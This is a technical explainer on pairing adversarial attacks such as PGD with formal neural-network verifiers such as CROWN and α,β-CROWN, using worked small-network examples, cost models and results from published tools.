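# Combining adversarial attacks and formal verifiers to find where neural networks fail

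## What attacks and verifiers can each establish

A neural network can fail on an input that differs only slightly from one it handles correctly. When the network is a classifier, researchers call such an input an adversarial example. An adversarial attack, also known as a falsifier, searches for a single failing input, while a formal verifier tries to prove that a whole region of inputs contains none. An attack that finds no failing input doesn't prove that none exists, and a verifier may run out of time or use estimates too coarse to give an answer. Engineers therefore often run the two together. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which placed first in the field's annual competition in 2026, includes an attack.

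### Local robustness, the margin and the three verdicts

Researchers most often check a property called local robustness. A classifier that labels an input x₀ correctly is locally robust at x₀ if it gives the same label to every input whose coordinates each lie within a small distance ε of those of x₀. For a photograph, this means that the label stays the same when each pixel becomes brighter or darker by up to ε, independently of the others. The allowed inputs fill a box with a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate.

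The margin m(x) is a number that is positive when the network behaves correctly at x and zero or negative when it fails. For a classifier, it is usually the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. The property is that m(x) > 0 for every x in the box. A counterexample is an input in the box at which the real network's margin is zero or negative.

Reducing a property to a single number loses little generality. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) showed how to encode any combination of "and" and "or" over linear conditions on the outputs in a few extra layers, so that the enlarged network outputs a single margin. Using a margin also helps in practice, because a verifier that bounds the difference between two class scores directly gets a tighter result than one that bounds each score separately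 and then subtracts.

When a property is checked on a box, it is violated if someone exhibits a counterexample, proved if a verifier shows that none exists, and undecided otherwise. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) sets out how the competition scores these outcomes. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earns nothing for a timeout or an "unknown", and loses 150 for a wrong answer. A tool that guessed "the property holds" would therefore have to be right more than 15 times in 16 to gain points on average. The competition's files describe the counterexample instead of the property, so its reports call a violated property *sat* (an input satisfying the description exists) and a proved one *unsat*.

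### Two bounds on one number

The property holds exactly when m*, the smallest margin anywhere in the box, is positive. Computing m* is very hard for all but small networks, but attacks give upper bounds on it and verifiers give lower bounds.

An attack evaluates the real network at particular inputs. Every input x it tries has a margin m(x) of at least m*, so the lowest margin it finds is an upper bound U on m*. Even one random guess gives an upper bound, though probably a loose one. A verifier computes a guaranteed lower bound L on m*, usually without evaluating the network at any particular input.

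If U ≤ 0, the attack has found a counterexample, so the property is violated. If L > 0, every margin in the box is positive, so the property is proved. If L ≤ 0 < U, the case is undecided. Further verification can raise L and further attacks can lower U, and either may settle the case.

A sound verifier never reports a violated property as proved. Here, that means L is a lower bound, though rounding in computer arithmetic complicates this guarantee in practice. A complete verifier settles every case if given enough time. Many fast verifiers are sound but incomplete. When L is negative, they can only return "unknown".

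### A network with two neurons

A very small example shows both methods succeeding and failing. It uses the ReLU, the most common nonlinear element in the networks that verifiers handle. A ReLU neuron receives a number z and outputs max(0, z). It is on when z is positive, passing z through unchanged, and off when z is negative, giving 0. Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and the margin

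m(x) = c − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

where c is a constant that can be set to make the property true or false.

We can work out the true minimum by hand. The two neurons' outputs add up to 2x₁ where both are on, x₁ + |x₂| where only one is on, and 0 where both are off. This sum is at most 2 in the box, so m* = c − 2. The margin takes this value along the whole right-hand edge, where x₁ = 1.

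The property holds with c = 2.5, where the smallest margin is 0.5, but is violated with c = 1.5, where the smallest margin is −0.5.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack, projected gradient descent or PGD, starts from some input in the box and repeatedly moves a short way in the direction that lowers the margin fastest. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference method. They wrote it as an ascent on the network's training loss. In terms of the margin, one step is

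x ← Π( x − η · sign(∇m(x)) ).

Here ∇m(x) is the gradient, the list of slopes of the margin along each coordinate. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, and η is the step size. The projection Π moves any coordinate that has left the box back to the nearest limit. The attack stops as soon as it reaches a margin of zero or less.

When c = 1.5 and PGD starts at (0.2, 0.1), both neurons are on, the margin is 1.1, and its gradient is (−2, 0). The attack therefore increases x₁ and leaves x₂ unchanged. After six steps of 0.1, it reaches (0.8, 0.1), where the margin is 1.5 − 1.6 = −0.1, so it has found a counterexample without any formal verification.

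If PGD starts at (−0.5, 0.2), both neurons are off and stay off under any small change of input. The margin is 1.5 everywhere nearby and the gradient is zero, so PGD never moves. However many steps it runs, it reports a best margin of 1.5, when the true minimum is −0.5.

This happens wherever x₁ < −|x₂|. That region is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and it has area 1 in a box of area 4, so a uniformly random start lands in it with probability 1/4. Every other random start leads to a counterexample if PGD takes enough steps. The probability that k independent random starts all fail is therefore (1/4)^k, which is about 1.6% for three starts and 0.1% for five. An attack that begins from the unperturbed input x₀ = (0, 0), at the centre of the box, also gets stuck in most software, because both neurons receive exactly zero there and the software sets the slope of a ReLU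 at zero to 0.

Random restarts are the usual remedy, and they also help with the less extreme problem of local minima, where every small step raises the margin although lower values exist elsewhere. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) gives this as the reason attacks include them. How much they help varies. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They concluded that methods relying on gradients alone were unlikely to do much better, though isolated points with higher loss might exist. Restarts mattered more in a case reported in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019). Attacks of 100 steps without restarts lowered an image classifier's accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%, but an outside evaluator who combined 100 steps with 1,000 restarts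 lowered it to 52.9% on a subset of 1,000 test images. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports higher attack success on all of its image datasets with only three random starts per input.

If a fraction p of starting points leads to a counterexample, then k starts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. In the two-neuron example, a long run of failed starts would be near-proof of safety, but only because the share of bad starts is known to be one quarter. In general, p is unknown. It could be one in a billion, or zero if the property holds, and the failed starts alone are not enough to tell these cases apart.

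### Linear relaxation

A verifier has to prove a property for infinitely many inputs at once. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, computes the range of each neuron from the ranges of the neurons before it. In the example, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both range over [−2, 2], so each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 2, and the margin is at least c − 4. This bound is sound but two units below the true minimum, because interval arithmetic ignores that both sums depend on the same x₁ and x₂. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) illustrates the problem with the same two sums on the same box. They add up to 2x₁, which lies in [−2, 2], but interval arithmetic treats them as independent and returns [−4, 4].

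Linear relaxation keeps track of the dependence. The verifier first finds lower and upper limits, l and u, on the input z to each ReLU. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is on throughout the box and the verifier can replace it with z. If u ≤ 0, the neuron is off throughout and the verifier can replace it with 0. Both replacements are exact. The relaxation loses accuracy at neurons with l < 0 < u, which can be on for some inputs in the box and off for others. Verification papers call these neurons unstable.

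For an unstable neuron the verifier encloses the bent graph of the ReLU in a triangle. Two sides follow the ReLU itself, a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z, where a is the neuron's output. The third is the straight line joining the graph's two ends:

a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The triangle contains every output the real neuron can produce, but also many that it cannot. A linear programming solver can use all these inequalities to compute a valid lower bound on the margin, but it is slow when a network has thousands of neurons.

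CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, avoids the solver by keeping just two lines per neuron, the upper line above and one lower line a ≥ αz with a slope α between 0 and 1. It then works backwards from the output. At each ReLU layer the margin depends on every neuron's output through some coefficient. Where the coefficient is positive, a small output makes the margin small, so CROWN substitutes the lower line. Where it is negative, a large output makes the margin small, and CROWN substitutes the upper line. The layers in between are already linear and need only a matrix multiplication. Once the calculation reaches the input, what remains is a linear function that lies below the margin everywhere in the box:

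m(x) ≥ a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + b.

Its minimum can be found without a search by setting each coordinate with a positive coefficient to its lower limit and each coordinate with a negative coefficient to its upper limit. The resulting input, called the relaxation witness, will later serve as a starting point for attacks.

In the example both neurons are unstable with l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line is z/2 + 1. Both enter the margin with coefficient −1, so both get the upper line:

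m(x) ≥ c − [(x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1] − [(x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1] = c − 2 − x₁.

The x₂ terms cancel, which interval arithmetic cannot account for. The right-hand side is smallest at x₁ = 1, where it equals c − 3. This lower bound is 1 higher than the bound from interval arithmetic and 1 below the true minimum.

That remaining unit determines what the verifier can prove. With c = 2.5, the property holds because the true minimum is +0.5, but the bound is −0.5, so this calculation does not prove it. Even a perfect attack would return U = 0.5, and the bounds −0.5 and 0.5 leave the case undecided. With c = 1.5, the property is false and the bound is −1.5. If PGD started in the flat triangle, U would be 1.5 and this case would also be undecided. The first bound is enough for a proof only when c is above 3.

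The main advantage of relaxation is that it needs little computation. Zhang and colleagues obtained guaranteed bounds for networks with over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. Reluplex, an early exact verifier, could take several hours on a network with 300 neurons.

The lower line gives a valid bound for any slope α from 0 to 1. CROWN sets α = 1 if u ≥ |l| and α = 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presents a successor, α-CROWN, which adjusts the slopes of all unstable neurons by gradient ascent on the lower bound. Because the limits l and u in later layers come from relaxations of earlier layers, better slopes tighten those limits too, and the resulting bound can be tighter than one from a linear programming solver that works with fixed limits. α-CROWN can't improve the bound in the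 two-neuron example, because only upper lines enter that bound and there are no slopes to adjust. The solver with the full triangle also returns c − 3 there.

### Branch and bound

When the relaxation is too loose, the verifier can divide the problem and try again. Over a smaller piece, the limits l and u lie closer together, some unstable neurons become fixed as on or off, and the triangles shrink. Branch and bound repeats this systematically:

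1. Compute a lower bound on the margin for the current subproblem.
2. If the bound is positive, discard the subproblem, since it cannot contain a counterexample.
3. Otherwise split it into two subproblems and put both on the list.
4. Stop with a proof when the list is empty, or with a violation as soon as any input tried along the way has a margin of zero or less.

One way to split is to cut the input box in two along a coordinate. The tutorial by Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describes two rules for choosing the coordinate. The plain rule takes the longest side. The other multiplies the length of each side by the size of that coordinate's coefficient in the linear bound and takes the largest product. In the example the bound c − 2 − x₁ does not contain x₂, so the second rule selects x₁. With c = 2.5, this is the whole proof:

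| Range of x₁ (x₂ from −1 to 1) | Lower bound on the margin | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | −0.50 | split at 0 |
| −1 to 0 | 1.17 | discard |
| 0 to 1 | −0.17 | split at 0.5 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.70 | discard |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.10 | discard |

Cutting along x₂ first would have been a worse start: both halves would have a bound of −0.17, and both would need further work.

Splitting the input box is impractical when there are many inputs. The box around an image with 3,000 pixel values has 3,000 sides, and halving each once gives 2³⁰⁰⁰ pieces. Verifiers for image classifiers therefore usually split on neurons, making one subproblem in which a chosen unstable neuron is on and another in which it is off. In the example, a verifier could first split on the neuron that receives x₁ + x₂. When that neuron is off, the bound rises to 0.5 and the subproblem needs no further splitting. When it is on, the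 bound is still −0.5, because at the corner (1, 1) the relaxation allows the other neuron an output of 1 when its real output is 0. Splitting on the other neuron as well gives two pieces with a bound of 0.5 each, which is the exact minimum.

Once every neuron in a subproblem is fixed, the network is linear there and no relaxation error remains. Xu and colleagues showed that branch and bound is still not complete if the bounds come only from propagating lines, as in CROWN. Some combinations of on and off contradict one another, so no input in the box produces them. Plain line propagation does not detect the contradiction and may return a negative bound for a subproblem that contains no inputs, leaving the verifier stuck. Xu and colleagues therefore call a linear programming solver, which does detect impossible combinations, on the subproblems where line propagation has stopped making progress.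 The later β-CROWN method builds the split conditions into the line propagation itself, using additional adjustable multipliers. α,β-CROWN, which takes the β in its name from this method, can bound tens of thousands of subproblems at once on a graphics processor.

### Why some cases stay undecided

No known method avoids the growth in the number of subproblems. Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample in a given region is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample can be checked quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Katz and colleagues, who built Reluplex, published this result in 2017. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) identifies and repairs gaps in the proof. It also shows that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output,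 as in the two-neuron example, provided the layer can be arbitrarily wide.

In their argument, the difficulty comes from the number of ways the neurons can be on or off. Once each neuron's state is fixed, finding a counterexample that fits those states is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. But n unstable neurons allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. If the number of ReLU neurons has a fixed bound, the whole problem can be solved in polynomial time.

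The two definite verdicts also require different amounts of evidence. A single input is enough to show that a property is violated, and Sälzer and Lange proved that whenever a counterexample exists, at least one can be written down compactly. No comparably short certificate is known in general for a property that holds, and the record of a branch-and-bound proof can be exponentially long.

In 2020, Xu and colleagues measured how much work their verifier needed on problems of three grades of difficulty, all for one small image classifier. On the easy problems it needed about 2,600 branches and 12 seconds on average, compared with 522 seconds for an earlier branch-and-bound method built on linear programming. On the hard problems it needed about 97,000 branches and left 13% of the problems undecided at the one-hour limit.

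## Running the attack before the verifier: order, budgets and cost

A branch-and-bound search can run for an hour, while an attack on the same network often takes seconds. If the attack finds a counterexample, the property is false and the search is unnecessary. Most tools therefore attack early and start the complete search only on cases that faster methods have not settled.

### The pipeline step by step

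The full sequence has five steps and stops at the first verdict.

1. Random samples: the tool draws inputs from the box, runs the network on each and stops if one is a counterexample.
2. PGD: the attack starts from random inputs or from the samples with the lowest margins.
3. Cheap bounds: one pass of CROWN or a similar method may already prove the property.
4. Optimised bounds: α-CROWN tries to raise a lower bound that was not high enough.
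5. Complete search: branch and bound runs until it has settled every subproblem or the time limit expires, in which case the verdict is "undecided".

Few tools use all five steps. According to Li and colleagues, α,β-CROWN usually runs PGD from a large batch of starting points, then computes bounds without splitting, and then runs branch and bound with further attacks on the subproblems. Counterexamples may be easier to find in the subproblems because the boxes are smaller. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool in the 2026 competition, stops after step 4.

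*PEREGRINN* (Khedr, Ferlez and Shoukry, 2020) presented uniform random sampling as a new way to catch unsafe networks early. Sampling works well when counterexamples fill a fair part of the input box. In the two-neuron example with c = 1.5, 14% of all inputs are counterexamples, so 20 random samples find one about 95% of the time. With c = 1.9 the share drops to 2.6%, and 20 samples usually fail. PGD from a random start succeeds three times in four in both cases, because it only has to start on a slope that leads to a counterexample.

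When an attack fails, a simple pipeline discards all the inputs PGD tried and the lowest margin it found, instead of passing them to the verifier. It does this because that margin can't help prove that m* is positive.

Li and colleagues also reuse the lower and upper limits on each neuron's input from the bounding steps when branch and bound starts. These limits stay valid in every subproblem because each subproblem covers only part of the original box. The verifier in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) computes them once, before any splitting, and never updates them, which saves time but makes later bounds looser.

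Partial proofs can also be reused. If CROWN proves that seven of a digit classifier's nine wrong classes can never overtake the correct one, only two need further work. MathWorks, the company that makes MATLAB, has a setting in its version of α,β-CROWN that drops the proved classes before α-CROWN starts, but it is off by default. The simple pipeline does not use the relaxation witness, the input at which the lower bound is smallest.

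### Rewriting properties so that attacks apply

Standard attack software looks for inputs that change a classifier's label, but many safety properties don't involve labels. DroNet, a network that steers a small drone, takes a camera image and outputs a steering angle and a probability of collision. A safety property for DroNet might require the steering angle to stay between −5 and 5 degrees whenever the collision probability is at most 0.1.

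*Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) introduces DNNF, a tool that turns a property into ordinary robustness problems. DNNF first negates the property to describe what a counterexample looks like. Suppose the property requires the angle s to stay between −5 and 5 whenever the collision probability p is at most 0.1. A counterexample then has p at most 0.1 and s either below −5 or above 5. DNNF turns each of these two alternatives into a separate robustness problem.

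DNNF then adds layers at both ends of the network. A layer at the front rescales the inputs, so that the attack always searches a box with sides from 0 to 1. The layers at the back contain one ReLU neuron for each condition in the description of the counterexample. The neuron outputs zero if the condition holds and otherwise the amount by which it fails. For the alternative with the angle below −5, the sum of these neurons is

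m(x) = ReLU(p(x) − 0.1) + ReLU(s(x) + 5).

To exclude an angle of exactly −5, DNNF replaces that limit with the next lower number the computer can represent. An image with p = 0.3 and s = −2 has a margin of 0.2 + 3 = 3.2. An image with p = 0.05 and s = −7 meets both conditions, so its margin is 0 and it is a counterexample. The rewritten network outputs the margin and a constant zero as the scores of two classes. If an attack finds an input whose first score is no higher than its second, that input violates the original property. DNNF also copies the network's inputs to the layers added at the end, so a property can relate inputs to outputs.

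Rewriting the property doesn't change whether it holds, but it affects how easily an attack succeeds. In the DroNet sum, one degree of steering counts as much as one unit of probability, so the gradient may mostly reflect the steering angle until the steering condition is met. The margin also never falls below zero, so it can't rank counterexamples by severity.

Shriver and colleagues compared five attacks and a random testing tool, TensorFuzz, with verifiers available at the time, allowing an hour per problem. On 100 problems for two self-driving networks, the verifiers found 33 violations. The attacks found 82, including all 33. The verifiers found violations only on the smaller network, which has about 10,000 neurons and on which the attacks were roughly ten times faster. On the larger network, with about 83,000 neurons, the verifiers found none, while the median time for a successful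 attack rose only from 20.2 to 20.7 seconds. Current verifiers run on graphics processors and accept more kinds of network, so the comparison with verifiers is out of date. The small increase in attack time is less likely to have changed, because an attack only has to evaluate the network and its gradient.

Results were different on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network has only five inputs. Neurify, one of the verifiers, was often faster than the attacks on these networks, and TensorFuzz, which uses random search, found more violations than any of the attacks did. TensorFuzz found none on the self-driving networks, which have 30,000 inputs. Random search covers far less of the input space when there are more inputs.

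DNNF is still in use. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) trains a network on data from a physical system and its controller, then uses DNNF to run standard attacks on that network.

### What the attack costs and saves

Suppose that the attack takes time a and the verifier takes time v. A share q of all cases is violated, and the attack finds a share r of those. Every case incurs the cost of the attack, which settles a share qr. The rest go on to the verifier, so the mean time per case is

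a + (1 − qr)v.

The verifier alone would take v, so the attack saves time when a < qrv.

An attack that takes 2 seconds and finds 90% of violations can save time when run before a verifier that takes 60 seconds, depending on how many cases are violated. If 30% are violated, the mean time per case is 2 + 0.73 × 60 = 45.8 seconds, almost a quarter less than with the verifier alone. If only 2% are violated, the mean is 60.9 seconds, slightly more than with the verifier alone. The break-even point is 3.7%. Running the attack adds at most 2 seconds to a case, while skipping it can mean spending 60 seconds on a violation the attack would have found in 2.

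The rule assumes that the verifier takes equally long on every case, which is rarely true. The attack saves the verifier's time only on the cases that the attack solves. If the verifier would have needed w seconds on average for those cases, and v is its average over all cases, the mean time becomes

v + a − qrw,

and the attack pays when a < qrw. The difference can reverse the decision. Keep v at 60 seconds and q at 30%, and suppose that the verifier finds the same counterexamples by itself in 5 seconds each. The attack then saves 0.27 × 5 = 1.35 seconds per case and costs 2, so it isn't worth running. If the verifier would have spent 200 seconds on each of those cases, the mean drops from 60 seconds to 8.

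Measurements in *Veriphi* (Deshmukh, Savin and Arya, 2026), a small project that began at a hackathon, suggest how large this effect can be. The project checked 512 images of handwritten digits with α-CROWN, with and without a fast gradient attack beforehand. α-CROWN alone took 1.21 seconds per image. With the attack first, the mean was 0.22 seconds, made up of 0.08 for the attack and 0.14 for the bounds. The attack found counterexamples for 40% of the images.

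The simple rule predicts 0.08 + 0.6 × 1.21 = 0.81 seconds, almost four times the measured figure. For the refined rule to fit, α-CROWN must have taken about 2.7 seconds on each image that the attack could solve and 0.23 seconds on each of the others. That is plausible if the optimisation stops once it has a proof and otherwise runs to its limit. Deshmukh and colleagues give only averages, though, so other differences between the two runs may account for part of the gap. The attack also settled the 40% of images that α-CROWN alone would have left undecided, because α-CROWN cannot show that a property is violated.

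### Bounds first, or both at once

Between the attack and the fast bounds, the step that takes less time per verdict should go first. That time is a/(qr) for the attack and b/s for the bounds, where b is the time the bounds take and s is the share of all cases they prove. The attack in the example takes 2/0.27 = 7.4 seconds per verdict. If the bounds take half a second and prove half the cases, they take 1 second per verdict, and running them first cuts the mean time for the two steps from 2.4 seconds to 1.5. The α,β-CROWN settings for ACAS Xu that MathWorks reproduces use this order, with PGD after the first bounding pass.

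Ladner and colleagues report that NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, first tests a fixed number of sampled inputs in simulation. If none fails, it computes a region that is sure to contain every output the network can produce from the box. It starts with a loose approximation of that region, then computes a tighter one, and finally computes the exact set of outputs where possible. For some benchmarks, its developers skip the loosest stage, depending on the size of the network and its input.

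The attack and the proof can also run at the same time. Shriver and colleagues recommended running many attacks in parallel, because no single attack was always best, and stopping at the first violation. They also recommended using verifiers alongside the attacks. Shriver's newer tool, Agate, which took part in the 2026 competition, runs a simple attack in parallel with interval arithmetic and splitting of the input box. Agate rewrites properties much as DNNF does, but puts all the alternatives into a single network.

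Running the attack and the verifier at the same time removes the wait for a failed attack. With separate processors, the 45.8 seconds in the example would become 44.3, a small gain for the extra hardware. The gain is larger when the attack is long. Shriver and colleagues restarted PGD until it succeeded or an hour had passed, so in a sequential pipeline the proof of every true property would have started only after that hour. On a shared graphics processor, which Agate uses for all but very small networks, the attack and the proof may slow each other down.

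### Setting the attack budget

An experiment on repairing networks showed how much an attack's value depends on the network. Counterexample-guided repair alternates between finding a counterexample and retraining the network to remove it, until a verifier proves that none is left. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, searched with an attack first and called the verifier only when the attack found nothing more. They ran BIM, which is essentially PGD, from ten random starts. As an alternative, they tried SpecAttack, which searches the whole input box and whose running time grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

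On a network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, repair with BIM was the fastest method in 70% of cases, and repair with the verifier alone was fastest in 26%. SpecAttack saved no significant time. On ACAS Xu, by contrast, BIM generally found no counterexamples, while SpecAttack was about ten times faster than the verifier. On two sets of even smaller networks, the verifier was already so fast that neither attack saved time.

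These results give three reasons to drop an attack: it finds almost nothing on the kind of network in question (r near 0), the verifier is fast on the same cases (small w), or few cases are violated (small q). Running both the attack and the verifier on a sample of similar problems gives estimates of r, w and q. The estimate of r is likely to be too high because it leaves out violated cases that neither method solved. The trial should also measure total time, because Boetius and colleagues found that SpecAttack sometimes increased the number of repair rounds and made the last verifier calls slower, which offset part of its speed advantage.

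A low r may only mean that the budget is too small. The ACAS Xu settings that MathWorks reproduces use 10,000 PGD restarts, while Boetius and colleagues used 10 with BIM. If one start in 1,000 leads to a counterexample, 10 starts will find one about 1% of the time, and 10,000 almost always will. Running 10,000 starts is practical on ACAS Xu because the networks are tiny and a graphics processor can run many starts at once.

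A very small attack budget can also make sense. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* uses ten PGD steps from one random start, before a search that may last 60 or 300 seconds. If such an attack takes 0.05 seconds and each success saves 60 seconds, it breaks even with one success in 1,200 cases.

Extending an attack that has already failed is harder to justify, because the remaining cases are mostly safe. In the example with 30% violated cases, the first attack finds violations in 27% of all cases and misses them in 3%. The missed violations make up 0.03/0.73, or about 4%, of the remaining cases. Another 2-second attack would have to find four fifths of them to save as much verifier time as it uses, even though the first attack found none of them. A different kind of attack may still manage this, as SpecAttack did on ACAS Xu. If none is available, the time is better spent on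 bounds.

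## Turning a failed proof into a starting point for the attack

When a verifier fails to prove a property, its lower bound on the margin is zero or negative somewhere in the box. The input where that bound is smallest, called the relaxation witness, is a natural candidate for a counterexample. Checking it takes one evaluation of the real network. If the margin there is zero or negative, the property is violated and the search ends. If the margin is positive, the witness is spurious, but an attack can still start from it, and the verifier can use it to choose the next split.

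### Finding and testing the witness

CROWN's lower bound is a linear function w·x + b, and the signs of the weights w give the witness, as described earlier. A coordinate with zero weight could take any value, but by convention it takes its lower limit. In the two-neuron example, the bound is c − 2 − x₁, so the witness is (1, −1).

With c = 1.5, the real margin at (1, −1) is 1.5 − 0 − 2 = −0.5, so the witness is a counterexample, and no input in the box has a lower margin. The verifier found it without taking a gradient step, whereas PGD gets stuck from one in four random starts. With c = 2.5, the relaxation gives −0.5 at the same input, but the real margin is 0.5, so the witness is spurious.

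Another candidate is the middle of the current box, which Hjort and Rezine (2026) test after a failed proof in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*. With c = 1.5, the middle is (0, 0), where the margin is 1.5. A verifier that tested midpoints and kept halving the range of x₁ would need two cuts to reach a counterexample, at (0.75, 0), where the margin is exactly zero.

Testing an input from the bound calculation is an established practice. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, did it in each subproblem, and noted that the earlier verifier BaBSR did the same with the solution from its linear programming solver. Their bounding method usually stops before it has fully converged, so the input may not be the exact minimiser, but the real margin at any input in the box is still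 a valid upper bound on m*.

Upper bounds also help someone who wants the value of m* and not only its sign. Li and colleagues describe how α,β-CROWN can compute it. The verifier runs PGD in every subproblem and discards any subproblem whose lower bound exceeds the lowest margin found so far. It can stop when the gap between the upper and lower bounds is small. With c = 2.5, the spurious witness gives an upper bound of 0.5. Splitting on both neurons raises the lower bound to 0.5 as well, which proves that m* is 0.5.

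### Attacks that start from a spurious witness

A smaller example shows why a spurious witness can be a good place to start an attack. Take one input x between −1 and 1 and the margin

m(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − x − 0.1.

The margin equals |x| − 0.1, so the counterexamples are the inputs between −0.1 and 0.1. Because the ReLU has a positive coefficient, CROWN replaces it with its lower line, here of slope 1, and the bound becomes x − 0.1. The witness is x = −1, where the real margin is 0.9. Starting there, PGD with steps of 0.25 reaches x = 0 in four steps, where the margin is −0.1.

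*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search* (Henriksen and Lomuscio, 2020) builds a verifier called VeriNet around this idea. VeriNet first computes linear bounds on the network's outputs. For each wrong class, it uses a linear programming solver to look for an input at which those bounds would allow that class to outscore the correct one. If the solver proves that no such input exists for any class, the property holds. Otherwise, VeriNet runs the real network on each input the solver returned. If an input is spurious, VeriNet starts gradient descent from it to reduce the correct class's score minus the wrong class's score, moving the input back into the box after every step. It splits a neuron only if this search also fails. The solver can return any input that meets the conditions, not necessarily the one where the bound is lowest.

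Henriksen and Lomuscio tested VeriNet on three small networks, with 48 to 1,024 neurons, that classify handwritten digits. VeriNet proved 810 cases and found counterexamples in 453, each in under a second. Only one of the 453 needed splitting. Neurify, the verifier they compared it with, reached its one-hour limit on several of those 453. Neither tool could resolve a further 81 cases, some of which may also have counterexamples.

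Results were less complete on larger networks. On a convolutional digit classifier with 4,804 neurons, at the largest perturbation tested, VeriNet found counterexamples for 19 of 50 images and left the other 31 undecided. Neurify found counterexamples for 12. These results support adding a local search to a verifier. However, Henriksen and Lomuscio did not compare their search with gradient descent from random starts, so the results don't measure how much the solver's starting point contributed.

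The linear bound also limits where a counterexample can be, because the real margin can be zero or negative only where w·x + b ≤ 0. In the two-neuron example with c = 1.5, this condition is x₁ ≥ −0.5, which excludes three quarters of the flat triangle where PGD gets stuck. A random start in the part of the box that satisfies the condition gets stuck with probability 1/12, compared with 1/4 for a random start anywhere in the box.

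A verifier can use the same condition to shrink the region left to check. With c = 2.5, a counterexample would need x₁ ≥ 0.5, and recomputing the bound on that slice of the box gives 0.10. The proof then takes two bounds, compared with five when the verifier halved the box. In *Out of the Shadows*, Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025) built a verifier that repeats this step inside branch and bound. It represents regions as zonotopes, which can be pictured as shadows of higher-dimensional boxes. When a proof fails, the verifier uses the signs of the coefficients to choose a candidate input, much like the witness rule, and tests it on the real network before splitting.

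### Linear programming and attacks as sources of witnesses

A linear programming solver that uses the full triangle relaxation for each unstable neuron finds the exact minimum of the relaxed problem and an input that attains it. *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (2022) describes the usual procedure, which is to solve the relaxed problem, check whether the solution also satisfies the real network's equations, and branch if it does not.

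Reluplex used an early version of this procedure. As Bunel and colleagues describe it, Reluplex keeps a value for every neuron and at first allows some to break the ReLU rule. It repairs these values one at a time, which may break other conditions, and splits on any neuron it has repaired too often. If all the conditions hold at once, the values describe a real counterexample.

The solver's witness can be better than the one from the signs of the weights. In the one-neuron example, the solver returns x = 0, a real counterexample. α-CROWN can reach the same lower bound of −0.1 by changing the slope of the lower line to 0.5. But the linear bound's only weight is then zero, so the sign rule picks x = −1 by convention, and this witness is spurious even though the bound is exact.

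The solver is slow. Li, Song and Li (2026) rejected it in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* because solvers mostly run on CPUs, while α,β-CROWN bounds thousands of subproblems at once on a GPU. The bounding step already computes the weights, so the sign rule gives a witness for every subproblem in a batch with very little extra computation.

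They rejected attacks on the real network for a different reason. When such an attack fails, it returns an input at which the real margin is positive, and the relaxation's bound may be positive there too. Suppose PGD gets stuck at (−0.5, 0.2) in the two-neuron example with c = 2.5. The upper lines overestimate the two neurons' outputs by 0.85 and 0.65 there, but the bound is still 1. Removing these errors would not fix the proof, which fails because the bound is negative at inputs further to the right.

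An attack can supply a useful witness if it runs on the simplified model instead of the real network. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CLEVEREST*, did this within counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a method that Clarke and colleagues introduced in 2000 for checking hardware and software. The general method repeats four steps:

1. Build a simplified model that fails whenever the real system fails.
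2. Look for a counterexample in the simplified model. If a verifier proves that there is none, the real system is safe.
3. Test any counterexample on the real system. If it fails there too, the property is violated.
4. If the counterexample is spurious, make the model more precise until it excludes that input, and return to step 2.

CLEVEREST builds its simplified model by merging neurons in a way that can only lower the margin, and refines the model by separating some of the merged neurons again. An earlier tool, CEGAR-NN, ran a complete verifier at every pass through step 2. CLEVEREST runs PGD first and calls the verifier only when PGD finds nothing. This works because a heavily merged network usually has many counterexamples that are easy to find. CLEVEREST also uses PGD to decide how far to merge initially, stopping before the merged network becomes easy to attack.

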